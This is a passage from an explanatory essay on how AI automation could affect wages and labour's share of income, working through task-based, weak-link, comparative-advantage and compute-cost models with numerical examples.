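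But millions can watch the same chess game, just as millions can read the same novel, and most of them want to watch the best players. Players who are merely very good usually aren't paid. Trammell notes that a few top entertainers could keep the labour share above zero while typical wages shrink to a negligible part of the economy. Imas told Patel that performers are the wrong model for relational work. A teacher or a nurse can look after only a limited number of people at once, so even the best of them would leave work for others.

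## How the tasks left to people gain or lose value

Most jobs consist of several tasks, and machines can usually do some of them long before the others. A worker's pay can therefore rise while machines take over most of her job, then collapse when they take over the rest.

Suppose a worker makes a product by doing ten tasks that take an hour each, and the product sells for $500. If materials cost nothing, an hour of her work brings in $50. Machines then take over nine of the tasks at almost no cost, and she finishes a unit every hour. Competition between firms pushes the price down, but if it falls only to $100, an hour of her work brings in $100. Then a machine becomes able to do the tenth task for $2 a unit. After that, nobody will pay more than $2 for an hour of her work, and if employing her costs $4 an hour on top of her wage, as in Ana's case, her work is worthless.

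The $100 in the middle of this story depends on how many other people can do the tenth task. If few can, firms compete for them, and the price of the product stays high enough to pay them well. If warehouse workers who earn $18 an hour could do it too, firms would hire them, make more units and cut the price to little more than $18. Her pay would then fall from $50 to about $18 before any machine could do the tenth task.

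The number of jobs depends on how much more customers buy. If they bought 1,000 units a week at $500 when each took ten hours of work, they would have to buy 10,000 a week to keep everyone employed once each takes one hour. If they buy 4,000, six in ten workers are no longer needed, even if those who stay earn twice as much.

### Why a half-automated job can pay more

Patel used the O-ring theory, in which one bad step can ruin a product, to argue that firms might not want people alongside very reliable machines. The same theory can explain why people gain from machines. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* models a job in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply together and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among them. When a machine takes over one task, she can spend more time on the others and do them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

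Suppose a consultant has eight hours to write a report that needs an analysis and a presentation. The quality of each part equals the hours she spends on it, and the report's score is the two qualities multiplied together. If she spends four hours on each, the score is 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine does the analysis at a quality of 4, she can spend all eight hours on the presentation, and the score rises to 32. If the machine's quality is 3, the score is still 24. Handing over the analysis makes the report worse only if the machine's quality is below 2, which is half the quality she reaches when she does both parts herself.

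*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on Imas's blog, works through the general case. If machines take over k of a job's n tasks, output rises when

machine's quality ÷ worker's original quality > ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k).

For ten tasks with nine automated, the right-hand side is about 0.77, so the worker would do better without machines that are less than 77% as good as she is. Machines that match her quality raise output tenfold, as in the opening example. If they are 90% as good, output rises less than fourfold, because the nine shortfalls multiply together. These figures assume that doubling the time on a task doubles its quality. The eighth hour on a presentation probably adds less than the first, so real machines would have to be more than 77% as good to raise her output.

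Autor made the same point in a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), writing that when every step is essential, improving some steps almost always raises the economic value of the rest.

Radiology fits this account so far. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by US regulators, yet radiologists are in higher demand than before. Besides reading scans, they compare them with patients' histories, decide what is urgent, communicate results and sign reports. AI doesn't explain all of the demand, since some of it comes from an ageing population.

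### Whether machines take the simple tasks or the hard ones

Autor and Thompson's argument that pay depends on which tasks machines remove is based on a longer study, *Expertise* (2025), which begins with two occupations that computers changed a great deal. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which fewer people can do. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and kept the counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do.

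| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018, adjusted for inflation | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their numbers rose by 175%. If the number of tasks lost to computers were all that mattered, the two occupations should have fared alike.

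To see whether the pattern was general, Autor and Thompson compared descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018, using software that matches sentences with similar meanings. They treated uncommon words that belong mainly to one field, such as engineering or plumbing, as signs that a task required expertise. According to their 2026 essay, when an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%. Employment tended to fall, because fewer people qualified for the job.

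The wage figures cover whoever held the job at the time. Accounting lost about half a million clerks' jobs, and the 39% rise leaves out the people who would have held them. Part of the rise may come from the least expert clerks leaving. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that clerks' numbers may also have fallen because businesses already had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

Autor and Thompson's framework gives different forecasts for how AI will affect people in the same occupation. For senior software engineers, AI takes over boilerplate code and routine debugging and leaves the design work, so their pay will probably rise. Junior engineers lose basic programming, their main contribution, and Autor and Thompson expect starting pay to fall. The effect on a job can also change over time. Amazon's warehouse software first removed the parts of the job that required thought. Its robots may now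 remove much of the physical work, leaving fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones.

### Weak links

The same logic can apply to a whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call tasks "weak links" when a huge amount of one can't make up for a shortage of another. For example, more tractors don't help a farm that has run out of seed.

In the table below, people do one of ten tasks and produce 10 units of it, while machines do the other nine. Total output is 1 divided by the sum of 1/x over all ten tasks, where x is the amount of each task done. This formula makes tasks depend on one another a little less strongly than Jones and Tonetti assume.

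| Output of each machine task | Total output | Share of income going to the human task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 100 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 92% |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 100% |

The people doing the tenth task work no harder in the last row than in the first, but they receive all of the income. This is because the machines' work has become so plentiful that one more unit of it adds nothing.

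The history of computing gives some support to this idea. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti. Computing power became so cheap that businesses now spend a smaller share of their income on it, even though they use far more. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

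Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. These results are uncertain, partly because they used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over in the past. They call this their "heroic measurement" and describe the paper as preliminary.

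### How wages can fall while people still have tasks

The weak-link table leaves out the people who used to do the other nine tasks. Many of them would look for work in the tenth, and pay there would fall as they arrived. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this movement and find that wages can collapse before machines can do everything.

In their model, machines can do every task up to some level of complexity, and people can do all of them. People have the harder tasks to themselves as long as machines are busy enough with the easier ones. Eventually there are more people than the remaining tasks need, and some go back to competing with machines. That happens when the share of tasks machines can do reaches

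threshold = machine capacity ÷ (machine capacity + human capacity).

If machines can do nine times as much work as all the people together, the threshold is 90%. The table shows wages and output up to that threshold, as multiples of their levels before any automation. The figures follow from Korinek and Suh's equations, assuming tasks depend on one another as strongly as in the previous table.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Total output | Wage |
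|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Wages more than quadruple, then fall back to their starting level by the time 90% of tasks are automated. Output is then ten times higher than at the start, and people still have the remaining tenth of tasks to themselves, but an extra worker adds no more than an extra machine would.

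Building more machines can postpone the fall. If machines could do 99 times as much work as people, the threshold would be 99%, and the wage at 90% automation would be about 30 instead of 1. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment in machines. In one of their simulations, AI quickly takes over a large group of tasks and wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up, because many hard tasks remain. Wages can rise forever if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be and enough of them are very complex. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse regardless of investment.

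Results in other models also depend on how fast the remaining tasks shrink. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income collapses if the loss of tasks that only people can do outpaces the gains from technology that makes workers more productive and from other economic improvements. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find that even in an economy heading for full automation, the share of tasks done by people shrinks slowly in the long run. But in their model, long-run wages still stagnate while output grows explosively.

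### The last task

Korinek and Suh's basic model treats all workers as alike. In practice, machines will fully take over some people's skills long before others'. Restrepo follows each skill separately and asks whether the economy is short of algorithms or of computing power.

If algorithms are the bottleneck, there is plenty of computing power, and firms adopt an AI system as soon as somebody works out how to build it. Automating a skill's earlier tasks can raise or lower its pay, but automating the last one always makes pay drop suddenly. The worker in the opening example earns $100 because nobody else, human or machine, can do enough of the tenth task, and her pay falls to $2 as soon as an AI system can.

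If computing power is the bottleneck, pay adjusts gradually. Suppose the system for the tenth task already exists, but chips are so scarce that running it costs $150 a unit. Firms keep paying her $100. When the cost falls to $100, they start using the system, and her pay then falls with the cost of computing, to $90, then $80 and so on. On either path, her pay ends at the cost of having a computer do her work, but the slower path gives her time to look for something else. Earlier automation caused sudden losses for telephone operators and gradual ones for hand-loom weavers.

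Restrepo says the real transition could combine features of both paths. He warns that where algorithms are the limit, inequality may rise sharply, with large, temporary premiums for workers whose tasks AI can't yet do and sudden losses for others.

Some models describe a more lasting advantage. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, wages fall for workers AI can replace but rise in line with national output for people such as doctors, teachers and managers, who use AI without competing with it. Workers needed to build AI do even better. But people in the model never change groups, so it can't show what happens to doctors when AI learns to do more of their work.

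The last task is also the one a firm gains most from automating. Suppose a firm like the one in the example has 100 workers, each working 2,000 hours a year. At $50 an hour, the wage bill is $10 million. A $10 million system that automates one of the ten tasks saves a tenth of the hours, or $1 million a year, and pays for itself in ten years. When only the tenth task is left and the workers earn $100 an hour, the wage bill is $20 million, so a $10 million system that automates that task pays for itself in six months.

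For this reason, the essay on Imas's blog suggests that people should worry more about truck drivers than about management consultants, although AI can already help with more of a consultant's work. A consultant does seven or eight different tasks, while a long-haul driver mostly drives, so a company that automates driving can save the whole wage. About 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living. A reader of the essay also concluded that firms might keep their workers until only one task was left and then replace everyone at once. Until then, the workers would become more and more valuable.

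People can also lose tasks because of where those tasks come in the process. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. A person in the middle of a chain has to read what the AI has done, do one step and hand the work back. If the step takes her five minutes and the reading and handing over take fifteen, a firm may give the step to the AI even if she does it better.

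### Which tasks might remain

Checking AI's work is the task most often suggested as one that will gain value. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of getting AI to do something is falling quickly, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and falls slowly if at all. They expect a shortage of people who can tell whether AI's work is right and take responsibility for it. They also expect companies to have people decide what to do, machines do it, and people check the result.

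Suppose an AI system drafts a contract for $1, and one draft in a hundred contains a mistake that costs $50,000. Without checking, the company loses an average of $500 per draft. A lawyer who catches every mistake for $200 per draft is worth hiring, and she receives nearly all the money spent on the contract. But if the AI's error rate falls to one in 500, the average loss falls to $100, and the company saves money by skipping the check. It would also save money by skipping the check at the old error rate if it bore only a fifth of the damage and its customers bore the rest. Catalini and colleagues use the term "Runaway Risk Zone" for cases where AI work is cheap to produce but too expensive to check. They warn that companies will have good reasons of their own to enter this zone, so the number of checking jobs may depend on who is legally liable for mistakes.

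Catalini and colleagues also consider the supply of checkers unstable, a problem they call the "Missing Junior Loop". People learn to judge work by first doing the routine version of it, which AI is taking over. Fewer new checkers could mean higher pay for the existing ones, at least for a time. But when experts correct AI's mistakes, the corrections can become training data for the systems that replace them, so checkers may be well paid for work that helps make them unnecessary.

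The paper is theoretical and assumes people can check AI's work well. Experiments on people working with AI give reason to doubt this, because adding a person usually made the results worse where AI was already better than people. Catalini and colleagues think using AI to check AI would create false confidence, because both systems could miss the same errors, but a company might still prefer that to a slow and expensive human check.

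Physical work has a different protection. Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse. Human walking, sight and dexterity improved over millions of years of evolution, while the ability to play chess had very little time to evolve. A plumber may therefore keep her work longer than an accountant. But the protection lasts only until engineers build machines that can do the work, and companies already run driverless trucks commercially on some routes. Restrepo's model assumes that AI will eventually control whatever machinery a job requires.

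Responsibility and human contact could protect other work. Radiologists sign their reports, and patients may want to hear bad news from a person. Restrepo doubts that the human touch puts any work beyond AI's reach. He imagines an AI therapist that is always available and as good as the best in the world, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human. He accepts that such a system might need too much computing power to be worth running, in which case therapists would keep their jobs. Somebody has to take responsibility for a bad diagnosis, but an insurer can cover thousands of AI diagnoses without employing thousands of doctors.

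The advantage of people and AI working together may also be temporary. Autor and Thompson point to chess and Go, where teams of a person and a computer briefly beat either alone, until computers improved so much that the person no longer helped. They think the same may now be happening in customer service. But they also point out that people are bad at imagining future work. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. New tasks like these could keep people's labour scarce, provided AI does not learn them just as quickly.

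### Why high pay is not evidence of safety

The worker in the opening example earns more on the day before a machine takes over the tenth task than at any other time in her career. Her pay reflects how scarce her work is at that point, not how close anyone is to automating it, and high pay makes automating it more profitable.

Pay can even rise because a machine could replace the worker. Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models people who value their work partly because others need them to do it. When a developer demonstrates a machine that could replace them, the work means less to them, and if wages adjust fully, employers have to pay more to keep them. The higher wage then gives employers more reason to buy the machine.

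High pay is not necessarily a warning sign. Accounting clerks' pay rose over nearly four decades, and more than a million still had jobs at the end. Hand-loom weavers also earned high pay after machines took over spinning, but only for a time.

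## If AI could do every task: comparative advantage and the cost of computing

A worker can earn a great deal by doing the one task machines can't do. But even if AI were better than people at everything from surgery to plumbing, an employer might still hire a person, because running AI takes computing power that could be used elsewhere. The person's pay would then depend on how much computing power it takes to replace them and what that computing power costs.

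### Hiring someone who is worse at everything

In his Noahpinion essay, Noah Smith describes a venture capitalist called Marc who types faster than his secretary but still has the secretary type his letters. To add some numbers, suppose Marc makes $1,000 an hour making deals and types twice as fast as the secretary. An hour of the secretary's typing saves Marc half an hour, worth $500 in deals, so he gains by hiring the secretary at any wage below $500 an hour.

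The secretary has the comparative advantage in typing, because Marc would give up more by doing it. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even someone who is worse than everyone else at everything. But Marc needs a secretary only because his time is limited. With unlimited time, he could type his own letters without giving up any deals.

Smith argues that *compute*, the computing power available to run AI, limits AI the way time limits Marc. In his example, one unit of compute can run an AI doctor for an hour-long appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the same unit could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so a patient who wanted the AI doctor would have to outbid the engineering firm and pay at least $2,000 for an appointment worth $1,000. The human doctor has no other use for her hour that is worth nearly as much, so she sees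 the patient, even though the AI's appointment would be worth five times as much as hers.

When Smith reposted his 2024 essay in 2026, he explained that he had only called it possible that people would always have good jobs, though many readers had taken this as a promise. He said this outcome requires a limit on AI that does not also limit people, such as a shortage of compute or legal restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use. A shortage of energy alone would not qualify, because people need energy too. Smith now presents the essay as a case for some restriction on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants.

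This is a large qualification, since the optimistic conclusion now depends on compute staying scarce. Smith thinks that could happen without new laws. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy prices have changed little over the same period, so he concludes that obstacles specific to making chips keep compute expensive.

### What happens to the doctor as compute gets cheaper

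If companies build more data centres, they will run out of $2,000 uses for compute and move on to less valuable ones, so the price of an AI appointment will fall. What the human doctor can charge depends on whether patients can make up for worse care by buying more of it, which Smith's example leaves open.

| Value of the compute in its best other use | Most the doctor can charge if five of her appointments are as good as one of the AI's | Most she can charge if the patient wants only one appointment |
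|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $900 | $180 | $100 |
| $800 | $160 | $0 |
| $500 | $100 | −$300 |
| $100 | $20 | −$700 |

In the middle column, her hour is worth a fifth of the AI's, so her pay falls with the price of compute but never reaches zero. In the last column, her work becomes worthless when the price of compute drops below $800. At $500, an appointment with the AI leaves the patient $500 better off and a free appointment with her only $200, so she would have to pay the patient $300 to match the AI.

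Digging a ditch is like the middle column, because a person who digs at a fifth of a machine's speed can dig in five hours what the machine digs in one. A medical diagnosis is more like the last column, because five poor diagnoses don't add up to a good one. Comparative advantage therefore protects people best in work where quantity can make up for quality, and a doctor in the position shown in the last column would have to look for such work.

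The price of compute could also rise again. Smith worries that doctors' work might pass from people to AI and then back to people ten years later, after medical schools had declined.

### Measuring a person's work in compute

Restrepo makes the argument precise with a model in which people and compute can both do every kind of work. For each kind,

work done = hours of labour + compute ÷ compute requirement.

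The *compute requirement* is the amount of compute needed to reproduce one hour of a person's work. A compute-hour is an hour on one AI chip. If an hour of bookkeeping takes 10 compute-hours, then 500 hours of labour and 2,000 compute-hours produce 700 hours' worth of bookkeeping. The formula adds the two, so it applies only if people can always make up for worse work by doing more of it, as in the ditch example.

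Restrepo assumes that AI researchers eventually make AI able to do every kind of work, with each kind requiring a fixed, positive amount of compute, and that the total amount of compute grows without limit. He then asks which work people would still do and what it would pay.

The answer depends on whether the work is *bottleneck* or *supplementary*. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more and more of to keep growing, and its price climbs without limit unless the amount grows. Restrepo suggests producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science and national security as likely examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. His examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and possibly the work of academic economists.

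Restrepo's use of the word "bottleneck" confused some people when he presented the paper at a conference. In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin recall that people there wanted him to choose another term. Most of them used the word for a small step that AI can't yet do, such as giving an AI system a bank account number. Restrepo means work that the economy can never have enough of, whether people or AI do it.

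### Why AI would do both jobs

Restrepo finds that AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. This looks like a mistake, because David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage seems to imply that only people should do the kinds of bottleneck work they are relatively better at.

Even if AI could do every task, human work would not become worthless, as an invented example shows. Suppose each unit of output requires one hour of engineering and one hour of nursing, and people have 100 hours in total to spend on either. AI needs 2 compute-hours to do an hour's worth of engineering and 10 to do an hour's worth of nursing. People have a comparative advantage in nursing because each hour they spend on it saves 10 compute-hours, while an hour of engineering saves only 2.

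Now suppose there are 1,400 compute-hours. If AI did only engineering and people did only nursing, there would be 700 hours of engineering and 100 hours of nursing. Output would be 100 units, and 600 hours of engineering would be wasted. If AI instead used the 1,400 compute-hours to do 200 hours of engineering and 100 hours of nursing, and people still did 100 hours of nursing, there would be 200 hours of each and output would be 200 units.

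People still specialise in nursing, as comparative advantage implies, but AI does both jobs. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's original example, with two countries and two goods, requires at least one country to specialise, but not both. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. AI corresponds to the larger country in an economy with a great deal of compute.

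Once AI does both jobs, output in the example is

output = (compute-hours + 10 × hours of labour) ÷ 12,

because a unit takes 12 compute-hours to make without people and each hour of labour saves 10 of them. Ordinarily, machines and workers make each other more productive, so adding machines raises the value of an hour of work. Here an hour of labour does exactly what 10 extra compute-hours would do, however much compute there already is. Economists call this an *additive* relationship. The wage settles at the value of the compute saved, which is 10/12 or 0.83 units of output an hour.

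| Compute-hours | Output | Wage per hour, in units of output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1,400 | 200 | 0.83 | 42% |
| 11,000 | 1,000 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 119,000 | 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.8% |

The wage rises when AI arrives and then stops rising. Because output keeps growing while wages stay still, the labour share falls towards zero, and it would do so even if nobody's pay fell. Restrepo proves more generally that total wages do not end up below their pre-AI level if compute and labour are the only scarce resources.

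The title of his paper, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to the shrinking share. If half the people in the example stopped working, output would halve with no compute and fall by 0.4% with 119,000 compute-hours.

### Work that AI leaves alone

Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people, but Restrepo finds that this doesn't lift their pay. Suppose replacing an hour of a pianist's playing takes 10 compute-hours at $3 each. If pianists charged more than $30 an hour, compute would be cheaper, so piano-playing stays entirely with people only if there are enough pianists to push their pay below $30. Such work could provide familiar jobs for a long time, but their wages wouldn't keep up with the economy.

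Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper, question whether compute can replace every kind of work. Spectators want to see people compete in athletics, as they do in chess, so it is hard to say how much compute would replace a runner. They also object to the assumption that doubling everything people consume doubles their satisfaction, since people's spending shifts as they get richer. If enough of it shifts to human work, as Imas expects, the labour share need not vanish.

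Benzell and Fradkin make a similar point with a Jewish ceremony, the *pidyon haben*, in which parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Benzell argues that, by definition, a machine can't earn that money. Fradkin could easily imagine a virtual priest collecting it, but Benzell replied that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted. Benzell sees an over 90% chance that the labour share will fall very far within a century of AGI, from about 60% now to perhaps 5% to 20%, and a less than 10% chance that it will fall below 1%. Fradkin doubts that a result about the infinitely distant future helps much in predicting the next hundred years.

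Restrepo illustrates that distant future with estimates of raw processing speed. He puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains still have between 80,000 and 8 million times the processing speed of all the world's computers. He cites an estimate that computers could one day reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would leave all human brains together with less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total processing speed. These figures don't measure how much work brains and computers can do, because AI may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

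### The wage in dollars

The most an employer would pay for an hour of someone's work, before overhead, is

compute-equivalent wage = compute requirement × rental price of compute.

If AI needs 10 compute-hours to do an hour of a person's work, and a compute-hour rents for $3, the person can earn at most $30 an hour. If the rental price drops to 3 cents, that maximum falls to 30 cents. After Ana's overhead of $4 an hour, she would be left with at most $26 in the first case and −$3.70 in the second. Her work becomes worthless when a compute-hour rents for less than 40 cents.

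The cost of the computing needed to do a person's work limits their pay only when it is below what they would otherwise earn. If an hour of a cleaner's work would take $500 of computing, the cleaner's pay depends on competition with other cleaners.

A wage of 30 cents might also buy more than it seems to. Suppose AI bakes bread, and a loaf takes one compute-hour and nothing else. A loaf then costs $3 when compute costs $3 an hour, and 3 cents when compute costs 3 cents. A worker whose hour is worth 10 compute-hours earns $30 an hour in the first case and 30 cents in the second, and either wage buys ten loaves. Overhead might also get cheaper if AI does the payroll and the checking. But the worker is worse off if compute gets cheaper and something she needs, such as housing, does not.

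She is also worse off if AI improves faster at her work than at baking. If the computing AI needs to do an hour of her work falls from 10 compute-hours to 1, and a loaf still takes one compute-hour, an hour of her work buys one loaf instead of ten.

### If the compute requirement keeps falling

Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each task stops falling at some positive level, which guarantees a positive wage for every skill, but that wage can be extremely small. A phone needs so little compute to multiply that any overhead makes a person's multiplying worthless. This doesn't matter to a person who can also nurse, because in Restrepo's model people do whichever of their tasks saves the most compute. But someone whose best remaining skill is as easy for AI as multiplication has no more valuable task to switch to.

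Compute requirements have fallen quickly so far. Thompson and colleagues report that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as training them with 22,000 times more compute would have, or roughly threefold every year. More efficient hardware contributed another factor of 45, or about 1.5 a year. These figures cover training AI to a given standard, not running it afterwards, so they are only a rough guide to how much compute a day's bookkeeping will take.

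Thompson and colleagues expect this progress to slow. Algorithms eventually reach theoretical limits, and chips are getting close to the scale of atoms. Ordinary microprocessors got 52% faster a year between 1994 and 2003, but 4% faster a year between 2015 and 2018. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, though Thompson and colleagues think these chips face the same limits. If compute stopped growing, the labour share would stop falling. In the nursing example, it would stay at 8% if compute never exceeded 11,000 hours.

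They also argue that some tasks need enormous amounts of compute for small gains. Their example was ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules. In August 2025, the best AI score was 16%, while people averaged 62%. That example is now out of date, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

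The argument that AI could do a task but be too expensive to use holds up better. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Maja Svanberg and co-authors that it would still make sense for decades to employ people for some visual tasks computers could already do, such as inspecting goods, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

### Copies of Marc

Marc would pay his secretary up to $500 an hour because there is only one Marc. An AI system with Marc's skills could run on as many chips as its owner could rent. If each copy runs on one chip that rents for $3 an hour, an hour of the secretary's typing saves half an hour of a copy's time, which is worth $1.50. The secretary still has the comparative advantage in typing, but the most anyone would pay for an hour of it falls from $500 to $1.50.

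Smith would reply that the chips wouldn't stay at $3. Technologists often tell him he has underestimated how cheap compute will get, and he answers that no amount of compute would defeat his argument. He argues that as AI makes society richer, people want more of what AI makes, which raises the value of AI's best uses. He concludes that AI's opportunity cost will rise without limit. He suggests that in a society with an average income of $10 million, people might happily pay $300 for a haircut.

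In Restrepo's model, by contrast, the real price of compute settles at a fixed level, because an economy with twice as much compute can do twice as much of everything. In the nursing example, a compute-hour is worth a twelfth of a unit of output whether the economy has 1,400 compute-hours or 119,000. A barber could charge $300 only if having AI cut hair equally well cost at least that much. Pay can rise the way Smith describes only if the amount of compute stops growing while its uses keep becoming more valuable, which is the condition he added in 2026.

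Arranging a trade can also cost more than the trade gains, which is one reason Patel doubted that people would fit into AI-run production. Suppose that explaining a job to a person, waiting for the result and checking it uses 12 compute-hours for every hour the person works. If that hour of work saves only 10 compute-hours, the firm loses 2 even if it pays the person nothing. A higher price for compute wouldn't help, because it would raise the cost of supervising the person as well as the value of their work.

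### Physical work

AI may need far more compute to load a dishwasher than to write a legal brief. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this difference to Restrepo's model by giving physical and cognitive work different compute requirements. If AI takes over the cognitive work first, people can move into physical work and earn the share of income that buyers spend on it.

In his numerical example, buyers always spend half their money on each kind of work. An hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much compute as an hour of cognitive work, and total compute grows by about 22% a year. AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years, and the labour share falls from 100% to 50%. It stays there until year 92, when there is enough compute for physical work too, and then falls to zero. Until then, total pay grows as fast as the economy, which is much better for workers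 than Restrepo's fixed wage.

The dates are not reliable. Bara puts the world's AI capacity in 2025 at about 10²² operations a second, but his example uses that number as the total for a whole year. Correcting for the roughly 32 million seconds in a year brings the automation of physical work forward from year 92 to about year 6. The example also includes the labour of only 500,000 full-time workers, and raising that to 3.5 billion delays the date to about year 50. The result also depends on buyers always spending half their money on physical work.

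Bara also considers that some essential physical work might take infinite compute to automate, in which case the labour share would stay positive forever. This seems unlikely for most manual work, because a human body already does it on roughly 100 watts. More plausibly, physical work will cost more to automate than office work for some years, and people who can do both will have more time to adjust than people who can't.

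### Is compute getting scarcer or cheaper?

The price of computing fell for most of its history. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Trammell described to Patel what he called a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of good uses for it.

AI may have changed this. Patel noted that an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had three years earlier, even though better chips were available and the world had much more compute. His explanation, which fits Smith's argument, is that as AI models improve, an hour on the same chip can do more valuable work, so using it for anything else costs more.

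In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) listed the price of an hour on an H100 as $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and $3.53 at the median advertised rate. The $3 compute-hour in the examples above is therefore about the real price.

Rental prices in multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips then fell by 30% to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12. On the rental platform Ornn, the hourly price of a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

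The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply after years in which the industry had assumed that demand was insatiable. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to offload rented servers.

A few weeks of falling prices are weak evidence that compute is becoming abundant. 财联社 attributes part of the drop to a new US export order, which left extra chips on the American market for a time. It also mentions higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres. The delays matter because a company with nowhere to put chips will rent fewer of them. Elon Musk confirmed the SpaceX price cut but said prices for the large clusters used to train AI were still rising.

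The compute-equivalent wage depends on both the rental price of compute and the amount of compute needed to do a person's work. If that amount falls threefold every year, the rental price has to triple every year to keep the cap at $30, from $3 to $9 to $27. An H100 that still rents for about $3 after three years falls far short of that. At a constant $3, the cap would be $10 after one year and $3.33 after two, which is less than Ana's overhead. A 40% drop in rental prices, as steep as the worst reported in November, would lower a $30 cap only to $18.

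## Whether wages could fall below the cost of living

Barnett thinks wages in general could fall below subsistence, which for Ana, the typist, is $8 an hour. His argument concerns what happens when the number of workers grows much faster than the equipment and land they work with, and it doesn't rely on the price of computing.

### Counting AI as extra workers

Barnett starts from a formula that economists often use for the output of a whole economy:

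output = A × L^a × K^b

L is the amount of labour, K is the amount of capital (machines, buildings, roads and so on), and A is the level of technology. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If a is 0.6, then 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. The wage equals labour's marginal product, which in this formula is

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so adding workers lowers the wage. Each worker then has less equipment and adds less to output.

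Barnett counts AGI as labour because he defines it as able to replace people in every task. The table shows how the wage changes if AI multiplies the amount of labour by 100.

| What changes | Exponents | Wage afterwards | Ana's $26 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour grows 100-fold, capital stays the same | labour 0.6, capital 0.4 | 16% of before | about $4 |
| Labour and capital both grow 100-fold | labour 0.6, capital 0.4 | unchanged | $26 |
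| Labour and capital grow 100-fold, land stays the same | labour 0.5, capital 0.3, land 0.2 | 40% of before | about $10 |
| As above, and technology improves 2.5-fold | labour 0.5, capital 0.3, land 0.2 | unchanged | $26 |

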